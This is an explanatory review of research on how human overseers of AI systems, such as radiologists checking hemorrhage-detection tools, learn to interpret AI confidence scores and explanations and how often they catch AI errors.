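# How human overseers adapt to AI outputs and explanations, and what oversight evaluation should measure

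## What is human oversight of an AI system, and what does it mean for an overseer to adapt?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people check what the system produces and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals depend on it when software reads scans, and employers depend on it when software ranks applicants. The EU's AI Act requires oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Overseers adapt as they learn from this work over weeks and months, forming expectations of the system and checking it more or less closely as a result, usually without writing any of this down.

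A radiologist in an emergency department, for example, might read head scans for bleeding after an AI tool has analyzed them. For each scan, the tool shows a probability score and, if it finds signs of bleeding, a flag and a highlight over the suspected bleed. The radiologist looks at the scan and writes a report that either follows the tool's finding or departs from it. The radiologist is the *overseer*, whose job is to check the AI's outputs and reject, correct or stop them when needed. Acting on an output is *reliance* on it. Some of the tool's findings will be wrong, usually with no visible sign of the error. A wrong output with no such sign is a *silent error*.

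### Monitoring and intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It consists of monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means checking the system's behavior and outputs against a benchmark, such as a professional norm or a performance threshold. Intervening means acting on those observations by correcting an output, halting a process, passing the case to someone else, or retraining the system. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms rarer and milder.

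Because the definition requires oversight to be deliberate, a colleague who happens to notice a wrong flag, without having been given the job, is not overseeing the tool. One person can hold two roles, and the radiologist both uses the tool and oversees it. Other overseers work further from the individual scan. A developer may watch the tool's accuracy over thousands of cases and retrain it when performance drifts, and a compliance officer may order the retraining.

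Monitoring fails if the information an overseer needs is missing, or if the overseer overlooks or misreads it. Intervention can fail even after perfect monitoring, because the overseer lacks the authority to act or enough time to do so during the shift.

Gaube and colleagues set out three aims for oversight, each more demanding than the one before. In *handover*, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as when a radiologist reads scans unaided because the tool is offline. In *error detection*, the tool is still running and the overseer has to work out which of its outputs are wrong. *Synergy* requires the overseer to override wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that the person and AI together do better than either would alone. Demonstrating synergy therefore requires an *unassisted baseline*, a measurement of how well the same people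 do the task without the AI.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview of the psychological research, reports that human-AI collaboration rarely beats the AI working alone. When the AI is better than human experts, adding a person tends to lower accuracy.

What does an overseer need in order to succeed? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions:

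- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives none, and neither does an override that everyone else ignores.
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation to see a risk coming and to know which action would avert it.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on an action and carry it through. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lose this if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
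- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who reviews a university's admissions software could use the override to push down applicants of color.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. Sterz and colleagues conclude that an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions, and add that effectiveness comes in degrees.

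An inspector can easily test a stop button, but epistemic access is much harder to inspect because it depends on what the overseer believes about the system. An overseer who has learned something false about a tool will feel as well informed as one who has learned something true, and the paperwork will look the same. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) reserves "effective" for human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" and contrasts it with a symbolic gesture. Similarly, *effective oversight* is a review that detects errors and prevents the harm they would do, while *nominal oversight* is a review that exists on paper or in a log, whether or not it can catch an error.

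### Detections and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors. They propose studying it with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people distinguish a signal from background noise. At its simplest, this means recording whether the AI was right on each output and whether the overseer accepted it. Suppose a radiologist reviews 100 scans, and the tool is right on 90 and wrong on 10.

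| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (90) | 81 | 9 (under-reliance) |
| AI wrong (10) | 4 (over-reliance) | 6 |

The *detection rate* is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the overseer rejects or corrects, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of its correct outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Accepting a wrong output is *over-reliance* and rejecting a correct one is *under-reliance*, in line with the definitions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance.

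Neither rate means much without the other. An overseer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate, and one who accepts everything never raises a false alarm. Langer, Baum and Schlicker separate two influences on the rates: sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias, which is how readily the person objects given the same evidence. A radiologist who has just been through a lawsuit may start to object at fainter hints. Both rates then rise, although the radiologist has become no better at spotting the tool's mistakes. (Statistics such as d-prime pull the two influences apart.)

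The table also shows why synergy is so hard to achieve. The tool's finding is a yes or a no, so rejecting a wrong finding produces a right answer and rejecting a right finding produces a wrong one. The pair gets 81 + 6 = 87 reports right, while the tool alone would have gotten 90. Right findings outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so the review would improve accuracy only if this overseer rejected fewer than 6 of the 90 right ones, a false alarm rate below about 7%. The review might still be worth having, since a missed bleed can do far more harm than an unnecessary follow-up scan.

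*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial tools with radiologists' reports on 3,409 head scans from Moscow. ICH is intracranial hemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull. The tools were right on 3,071 scans and wrong on 338, with 45 missed bleeds and 293 false flags. The radiologists' reports contradicted all 338 errors and 16 of the correct findings, which gives a 100% detection rate for tool errors and a 0.5% false alarm rate.

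These figures probably overstate what the checking achieved. Radiologists were free to ignore the tool, so a perfect detection rate may only mean that they read scans very well by themselves, and the sample has no unassisted baseline to check this. The two experts who decided the correct answers had also seen the radiologists' reports and the tools' results. The term "false alarm" also sounds too harmless here, because 12 of those 16 correct findings were real bleeds that the tool had flagged and the radiologist had left out of the report.

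Detection can be far lower when the overseer has not worked through the case independently. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test of this with Claude Code, a coding agent that asks the programmer's permission before it runs a command. Partway through each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a plainly dangerous command. This is a *seeded error*, an error placed on purpose to see whether the overseer catches it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. They were working in a test environment with no project of their own at stake, so programmers at work may do better. Anthropic was also making a case for replacing such approvals with an automatic check.

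Papers define these words differently. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where the overseers are language models, a "hit" is an error correctly rejected, so the hit rate is the detection rate above. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is correct advice that the person accepts, and a false alarm is wrong advice that the person accepts, counted only where the person had first disagreed with the AI. Even ignoring that restriction, the radiologist in the table would have a false alarm rate of 40% under this definition instead of 10%.

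### What research on older automation found

Pilots and plant operators oversaw automatic systems long before radiologists oversaw AI. Many of the "new" problems of AI oversight are "not so new at all", as Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg put it in a talk summarized in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues. The best known is *automation bias*, the tendency to use an automated aid's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", in a definition quoted by Sterz and colleagues. It produces two kinds of error. A radiologist may report a bleed that isn't there because the tool flagged one, or miss a real bleed because the tool didn't flag it. *Complacency*, which overlaps with automation bias, means watching a system less closely because one regards it as reliable. Sterz and colleagues point out that this can be rational,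 since checking a dependable system takes time from other work. If nothing bad happens for a while, complacency may develop into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why the problem gets worse as the automation gets better. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, including the rare, abnormal situations. Skills and knowledge fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner when something goes wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they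 are, which leaves the oversight nominal. Automatic control can also hide a failure by compensating for it, as the autopilot of a China Airlines jet did in 1985 after an engine lost power. The plane rolled and fell steeply once the crew disengaged the autopilot. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Her argument also complicates the ranking by Gaube and colleagues, who treat handover as the least demanding aim, because lost practice does the most harm there. A radiologist who opens only the scans that the tool has flagged gradually loses the practice that comes from reading every scan.

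### What an overseer adapts to

*Adaptation* is the change, through experience, in what an overseer expects of an AI and how they check it. It is broader than automation bias and complacency, which describe people who end up checking too little, because adaptation can lead an overseer to check either more or less. It depends on *exposure*, the number of the AI's outputs that the overseer has already reviewed.

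The radiologist in the example has three things to learn about. The first is the tool's outputs, meaning how often its flags are right and on what kinds of scan they go wrong. The second is the confidence display. A score is well *calibrated* if, for example, about 90% of findings scored at 90% prove right. People can learn to correct for a poorly calibrated score. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that participants adjusted with practice even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. The third is the tool's explanations, here the highlighted patch, which a radiologist may learn to look at first, perhaps ignoring the rest of the scan.

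*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who use such a tool, and their comments illustrate the first kind of learning. Many attributed the tool's false flags to image artifacts and harmless calcium deposits, including deposits along the falx, the membrane between the two halves of the brain. A radiologist who knows this can dismiss a false flag quickly and spare the patient a needless follow-up. But the same expectation can lead the radiologist to dismiss a flag beside the falx that marks a real bleed. This gap between the expectation and what the tool has done is a *mismatch*. Two of the 12 flagged bleeds that the Moscow radiologists left out of their reports were in that region. The overlap is only suggestive, because the tools and hospitals were different and Khoruzhaya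 and colleagues attributed both misses to changes left by surgery.

Learned distrust can extend beyond single regions of the brain. In the survey, 33 of 65 radiologists said they trust the tool when it agrees with their own reading, and 2 said they trust it when it conflicts. If they act as they answered, the tool will almost never change a report, even when the radiologist has missed something.

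Suspicion of an AI can also help overseers catch its errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected a wrong first opinion more readily when it came from an AI than from a human colleague, with roughly twice the odds of a correct final decision. They also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly found. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader than with a human (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI flagged too many healthy patients at the chosen threshold.

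Overseers can change how much they check without having adapted to the AI. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that they check less when the stakes are low or time is short, whatever they think of the AI. A radiologist who spends less time on each flag in June than in January may have learned something about the tool, or may just have more scans to read.

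## How do people learn what an AI's confidence score means?

When the radiologist's tool shows "90%" confidence beside a suspected bleed, nine in ten such flags may be real bleeds, or only seven in ten, or the score may be only weakly related to how often the tool is right. The screen doesn't show which of these is true, so the radiologist has to learn what the score means by using the tool and seeing how its findings turn out.

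### How scores compare with accuracy

An image classifier computes a probability as it sorts each image, whereas a language model can write a percentage next to its answer if the prompt asks for one. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) caution in *ConfidenceBench* that these percentages may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

Written confidence scores can be badly off. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of settling 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models can name the author of a text. Sánchez (*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, 2026) had models answer questions about images of charts and tables.

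| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Settling open conjectures | 62% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Naming an author | 43% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reading charts and tables | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Reading charts and tables | 98% | 97% |

The gap on the conjectures comes partly from the design. The model chose the problems itself and kept those it rated at 50% or better, which favors problems that look easier than they are. The chart test is closer to an overseer's situation. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6-sol both averaged 98% confidence, but Gemini was wrong about one time in six and GPT-5.6-sol about one time in 34. Someone who had learned to interpret one model's scores would misjudge the other's after switching.

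Some models instead understate their confidence. *Frontier models need only one text* found this in Anthropic's Claude models, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues found it in Claude Opus 4.6 on all four of their question types. In their test of 15 models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent, was the worst calibrated. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a score keeps its meaning, or gets more accurate, when a vendor updates the model.

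The meaning of a confidence score can also vary across cases for the same model. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave an average confidence of 88% and were more overconfident on harder tasks. An overseer who learns what "90%" means on routine cases will trust it too much on hard ones, and ordinary experience does little to correct this kind of mismatch.

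All of this assumes that higher scores go with more accurate answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow case study of how models judge an author's age, found that for five of six frontier models, stated confidence either didn't help identify the right answers or tended to be higher on wrong ones. Overseers can learn to correct for a score that always runs ten points high, but if the score is unrelated to accuracy, the best they can learn is to ignore it.

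### Confidence in words

Language models also express confidence in words, with phrases such as "almost certain" or "I think". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) calls this verbalized uncertainty. Overseers already have an interpretation of these phrases, because they have spent their lives learning what other people mean by them.

People's usual reading of a phrase like "very likely" may not fit a model. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected people's numerical interpretations of 115 confidence phrases. They then fitted values for the phrases as OpenAI's GPT-4o used them on a set of science questions, choosing the numbers that best predicted which of its answers were right. People take "very likely" to mean about 85%, but the fitted value was 36%. For "almost certain" the figures were 92% and 68%. The order of the phrases also changed, with "I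 think" at 71%, well above "very likely". The fitted values are rough (the one for "likely" was zero, which is implausible as a true rate), and they come from one older model on one set of questions. But they suggest that an overseer cannot safely assume a model's phrases mean the probabilities people usually give them.

How people interpret expressions of confidence also depends on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, both in that language and in English. Participants read a hard trivia question and the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose either to rely on the reply or to look the answer up. On average, they relied on strongly worded replies 65% of the time. On a separate set of exam questions, GPT-4o was wrong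 about 15% of the time when it used strong wording. Japanese speakers were more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English, probably because hedging is more conventional in Japanese and so signals less doubt. Earlier work cited in the paper found that people rely even more on answers that don't express any level of confidence, so readers may take an unhedged answer as certain.

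Participants saw only the first words of each reply, so their choices show how people interpret an AI's words before they have learned anything about the AI.

### An experiment on learning the signal

ZhaoBin Li and Mark Steyvers, in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether experience can replace such first readings. They recruited 200 people online for about nine minutes. In each of 50 rounds, a participant watched colored dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which color had the most dots, along with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right, found out immediately whether that judgment was correct, and earned a cent if it was. The colors actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do better than chance only by learning how the score related to whether the AI was right.

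Li and Steyvers split participants into four groups and gave each a different relationship between the AI's confidence score and its accuracy. The AI was right half the time in every group. The table shows the median confidence score in each group and how well participants did in the first ten rounds and the last ten.

| Group | Typical score when AI was right | Typical score when AI was wrong | Correct judgments, first 10 → last 10 | Detection rate, first 10 → last 10 |
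|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% → 86% | 52% → 82% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% → 87% | 38% → 81% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% → 88% | (shown only on a graph) |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% → 69% | 32% → 65% |

In *Learning to Trust*, a "hit" means accepting a right answer and a "false alarm" means accepting a wrong one, so the detection rates above are 100% minus the paper's false alarm rates. Subtracting its hit rates from 100% gives the share of right answers that participants wrongly rejected, which fell in the standard group from 28% at first to 10% at the end.

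At the start, people took the scores more or less at face value. Those with the overconfident AI caught only 38% of its errors, because many of the errors came with middling scores that looked good enough to accept. By the last ten rounds they did about as well as the standard group. The reversed group began below chance, because taking the scores at face value led them to accept wrong answers and reject right ones. They averaged 69% correct by the end, but 44% of them were non-learners, which Li and Steyvers defined as people who judged no more than 60% of the last 20 rounds correctly. Fewer than 15% were non-learners in each of the other groups.

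### A model of the learning, step by step

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model of what a participant believes. Each person carries around a rule for translating the displayed score *c* into a *perceived accuracy* *v*, the probability that the AI is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \cdot \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Both sides are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 90% has odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of 2.20, while 50% has log-odds of zero and 10% has −2.20. On this scale the rule is a straight line. The intercept *b* is baseline trust, which raises or lowers perceived accuracy at every score. The slope *w* is sensitivity, or how much a difference in the score changes the person's belief. A slope of zero means the person ignores the score, and a negative slope means the person treats a higher score as a sign of lower accuracy.

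After each round the person compares belief with outcome. The outcome *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the prediction error is *g* − *v*. Both quantities then move by a fraction of that error, the learning rate *α*:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha\,(g - v) \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha\,(g - v)\cdot\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Li and Steyvers estimate that participants started, on average, with a baseline trust of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.69. Such a person might see a score of 90% when the AI turns out to be wrong.

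1. Perceived accuracy in log-odds is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20, or about 2.12, which corresponds to 89%.
2. The AI was wrong, so the prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89.
3. With an assumed learning rate of 0.1, baseline trust falls by 0.09, to 0.51.
4. Sensitivity falls by 0.1 × 0.89 × 2.20, or about 0.20, to 0.49.
5. The next time the display shows 90%, perceived accuracy is 0.51 + 0.49 × 2.20 in log-odds, about 1.6, which corresponds to 83%.

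The single mistake also changes how the person interprets scores other than the one shown with it. At a displayed 50%, perceived accuracy falls from about 65% to 62%, but at a displayed 10% it rises from 29% to 36%. It rises because the person has become less sensitive to the score, so a low score reduces perceived accuracy less than before.

People learn much less from right answers. If the AI had been right at 90%, perceived accuracy at that score would have risen only from 89% to 90%, since the person expected a right answer. At the same learning rate, it would take seven right answers in a row at 90% to undo the effect of the one mistake.

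Some of the learning rates that Li and Steyvers fitted are far above 0.1. In the overconfident group, baseline trust moved at a rate of 0.46 after an error and 0.29 after a right answer. By the end, the group's baseline trust had dropped to −1.9, and the perceived accuracy of a displayed 50% had fallen from about 65% to 13%. In the underconfident group, baseline trust had risen to 2.5, and the perceived accuracy of a displayed 50% was 92%.

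According to the model, the people who never learned the reversed signal started with the same assumption as everyone else, that a higher score is better, and also gave it up. But their sensitivity to the score ended at almost zero (0.01), while the learners' reached −2.15. The non-learners had stopped using the score and were more or less guessing. After an error, the learners adjusted their sensitivity about 30 times as fast as the non-learners.

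The model's predictions matched 75% of individual judgments, which is good for so simple a rule. But people may not be using anything like log-odds. Someone who accepted every answer above a certain score, and moved that cut-off after mistakes, might behave in much the same way.

### What the experiment leaves out

Participants learned the truth within about a second after every round, whereas a radiologist may learn only weeks later, if ever, whether a dismissed flag marked a real bleed. Li and Steyvers list immediate feedback as a limitation and expect learning to be harder when feedback comes late or not at all.

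Errors were also very common. An AI that is wrong half the time makes about 25 errors in 50 rounds, and the worked example shows that people learn mostly from errors at high scores. If an AI is wrong once in 100 outputs, about 60% of overseers will see no error in their first 50. Those overseers may well conclude that its high scores deserve full trust, having seen no evidence against this.

The scores in the experiment were also much more informative than real scores usually are. The distributions that Li and Steyvers used imply that in the standard group, answers with a score of 60% were right about 96% of the time, and answers with a score of 40% about 4% of the time. In the overconfident group, the whole scale was shifted upward. Answers with a score of 90% were almost never wrong, and a participant who found the new cut-off, around 75%, could judge nearly every answer correctly. By contrast,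 Gemini 3.1 Pro's average confidence of 98% on the chart questions is possible only if its wrong answers had an average confidence of at least 86%, which makes them hard for an overseer to tell apart from the right ones.

The experiment was harder than real work in one respect, because the participants could not check the AI's answer themselves the way a radiologist can by looking at the scan.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, show what happens without feedback. They asked 126 people to say which of three American cities a photo showed. Participants answered first, then saw an AI's answer and its score, and could change their minds. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average score was 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group. After ten practice photos without feedback, only 29% of those with the underconfident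 AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognized the problem. Most thought that the scores were about right. (Ten photos could hardly have told them, since the difference between 70% and 80% is one answer in ten.)

The inflated and deflated scores still affected what people did over the next 30 photos. People adopted the AI's advice at a rate of 70% with the overconfident AI, 57% with the well-calibrated one and 40% with the underconfident one. The well-calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, the overconfident one by 7.2 and the underconfident one by 6.5, although all three gave equally good advice.

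In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers told participants how the AI's scores related to its accuracy and gave them feedback on each practice photo. About three quarters of those with miscalibrated AIs now recognized the problem, but their accuracy barely improved. Adoption of the overconfident AI's advice fell from 70% to 46%, and people accepted fewer of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. They had learned that the score was too high and apparently concluded that the AI was less accurate than it was. Because participants received the warning and the feedback together, the experiment cannot show which caused the overreaction.

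### When scores have little effect

In other experiments, people barely use the score. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with a language model's answers, half of them wrong. Participants agreed with the AI 66% of the time when shown one overall uncertainty score and 67% of the time without it. Their accuracy was 62% with the score and 66% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants had only eight questions in which to learn how informative the score was, and it came from the model's own estimate, which may not have been very informative.

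More detailed displays did change behavior. When the interface shaded the words the model was least sure of, agreement rose to 73% with no gain in accuracy. When it instead broke the uncertainty down by reasoning step, participants opened the links supplied with the answer on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty information. Some people apparently used the display as a substitute for checking the answer.

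In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), high AI certainty raised people's confidence in their own decisions by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, compared with low certainty.

Experienced people who have other information about the AI may use its score least of all. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 skilled players teamed up with 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer. The researchers noted the reasons players gave aloud. Players cited scores for 2.2% of revisions, and following the scores led to the right answer only 52.3% of the time. In 54.8% of revisions, players followed the answer the two AIs agreed on, which was always right. Scores may also have influenced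 players who didn't mention them.

One problem was that different people had built the AI systems, so their scores did not mean the same thing. When asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Players coped by learning about the systems instead of the scores. On the hardest questions, when the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% later.

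A confident mistake could still matter a great deal. One AI teammate answered a question early with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence, when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game. The model in *Learning to Trust* would predict a large loss of trust after this mistake, but the players may just have been reacting to how silly the answer was.

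*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarizes earlier work by Rechkemmer and Yin that fits this pattern. Stated confidence influenced whether people believed an answer, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. The score probably matters most when people have little other information, as in the dots experiment, where they had none.

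### Effects on the overseer's own confidence

A score can also change how confident overseers are in their own judgments. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. They practiced with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then continued without it. During practice, one group saw the AI's original scores, which were too cautious for its accuracy, another saw scores corrected to match its accuracy, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers.

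Only the group that saw the cautious scores became better calibrated in its own judgments. Its average calibration error, where zero is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, mainly because people gave fewer extreme answers. They improved no more than the other groups at telling the cells apart. The corrected scores accurately reflected the AI's reliability, but the AI was right 94% of the time, so most of them were close to 100%. They therefore gave already overconfident novices no example of caution to follow.

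This complicates the obvious advice to calibrate every score. An overseer deciding whether to overrule a tool has to weigh the tool's confidence against their own. Calibrating the scores makes the tool's confidence more accurate, but in this experiment it did not make people's confidence in their own judgment more accurate.

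## What do an AI's explanations change in how people check it?

An overseer can do little with a confidence score except believe or discount it, but can inspect the reasons given in an explanation. Designers often add explanations hoping that a bad reason will reveal a wrong answer, but a good-sounding reason can also make a wrong answer easier to accept.

Suppose an employee of a property company checks an AI's replies to tenants before they go out. A tenant whose lease ends on July 31 asks for the last day to give notice, and the AI answers June 16. The lease requires 60 days' notice, so the right answer is June 1. The AI might support its answer in either of these ways:

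> Clause 14 requires 45 days' notice before the lease ends on July 31.

> Leases normally require enough notice for the landlord to find a new tenant. Given this tenancy's length and end date, June 16 gives both sides reasonable time and fits the agreement's terms.

If the explanation gives the clause number, the overseer can open the lease at clause 14, see 60 days instead of 45, and correct the date within a minute. The longer explanation reads well but contains nothing to look up. The overseer would have to search the lease to find the error, just as they would with no explanation, and the reassuring tone may make that search feel unnecessary.

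In signal detection terms, the clause number improves sensitivity, while the fluent paragraph shifts response bias. With the fluent paragraph, the overseer objects less often to any answer, right or wrong, so the detection rate and the false alarm rate both fall. Overall accuracy cannot separate the two effects, because a gain on right answers may cancel a loss on wrong ones.

### Cheaper checking

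Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people over-rely on AI because checking its output takes effort that accepting it doesn't. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking take much less effort.

Their account is verbal, but made-up numbers for the lease show how it works. Suppose the overseer thinks that one date in 20 is wrong, and that a wrong date takes two hours to fix. Accepting every date unchecked then leads to an average of six minutes of corrections per reply. Accepting therefore saves time if checking means searching the lease for 15 minutes, but not if it means opening one clause, which takes a minute.

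Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, most of whom had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and that path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

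The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected an effect in the medium ones. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. Written directions ("left, left, up, right") did not help, presumably because following them through a maze is slow. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, as the account predicts.

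In the most extreme version, the display turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. But a system that can detect that its path crosses a wall could correct its answer. Even the ordinary highlighting was a favorable case, because every wrong answer had a visible flaw, unlike the fluent paragraph about the lease.

### More convincing answers

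*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) makes the best case for the opposite worry. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, so anything that made them follow it more would have looked like an improvement. The 2020 study instead used an AI that was as accurate as unassisted people. Its 1,626 crowd workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

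On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and unassisted people 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score were right 89% of the time. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI's answer did not improve accuracy further (88%). On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Participants had good reasons to stay alert, since they learned the correct answer after every item on the review tasks, and following the AI blindly would not have earned them the bonus for high accuracy.

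The researchers also tried to weaken the persuasive effect by highlighting the best evidence for the other answer as well when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often. Doubting the AI's answer helps only if the person can then find the right one, and people's accuracy on those items did not improve significantly.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, which would reconcile the maze and review results. Anyone can trace a highlighted path through a maze and see whether it reaches the exit. Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the AI, but they don't settle whether the reviewer liked the beer. An accurate account of the AI's reasoning may help a developer looking for bugs but be of little use to someone judging a single answer.

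Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others, people and AI together did not do better than either alone. In the remaining three, which include the review and LSAT experiments, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. One of their five successes is also a trivia study that Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed as a case where the AI did better alone.

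### Confidence without better detection

More recent experiments have separated the effect of an explanation from that of the answer it comes with. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* by showing the AI's answer before the explanation. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. Students chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change it again. The explanation was either a paragraph from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map of the image areas that had most affected another model's answer.

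| Stage | Share correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they read its explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. In cases where a student had first disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, Cohen and colleagues found that 33.7% of students' answers were correct both before and after the explanation. The explanations apparently neither helped students find errors nor led them to make more. The sample is small, and no group got a third look without an explanation, so some of the added confidence may have come from having another chance to think.

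In an experiment on political news, people changed their answers more often after detailed AI explanations than after brief ones. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, had 124 people each label three news snippets as left, center or right. Participants then saw a label from OpenAI's GPT-4o, with either a brief explanation (one sentence) or a detailed one (three bullet points), and could change their own label. They changed 37 of 186 labels (20%) after detailed explanations and 14 of 186 (8%) after brief ones, so the odds of a change were about three times as high with the detailed explanations. When participants had first disagreed with the AI, they adopted its label in 32 of 76 cases after a detailed explanation and 10 of 68 after a brief one.

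News bias has no objectively right answer, so Wang and colleagues compared each label with the rating that AllSides, a media-bias website, gives the publisher. After detailed explanations, people moved to the publisher's rating 12 times when the AI's label matched it, and away from it 13 times when the AI's label did not. Their confidence rose by about the same amount in both cases (0.46 and 0.45 points on a seven-point scale). But the researchers generated the brief and detailed explanations separately, and the AI's label differed between them for eight of the 60 articles, though the effect held without those articles. No group saw a label without an explanation, so the label itself may account for some of the rise in confidence.

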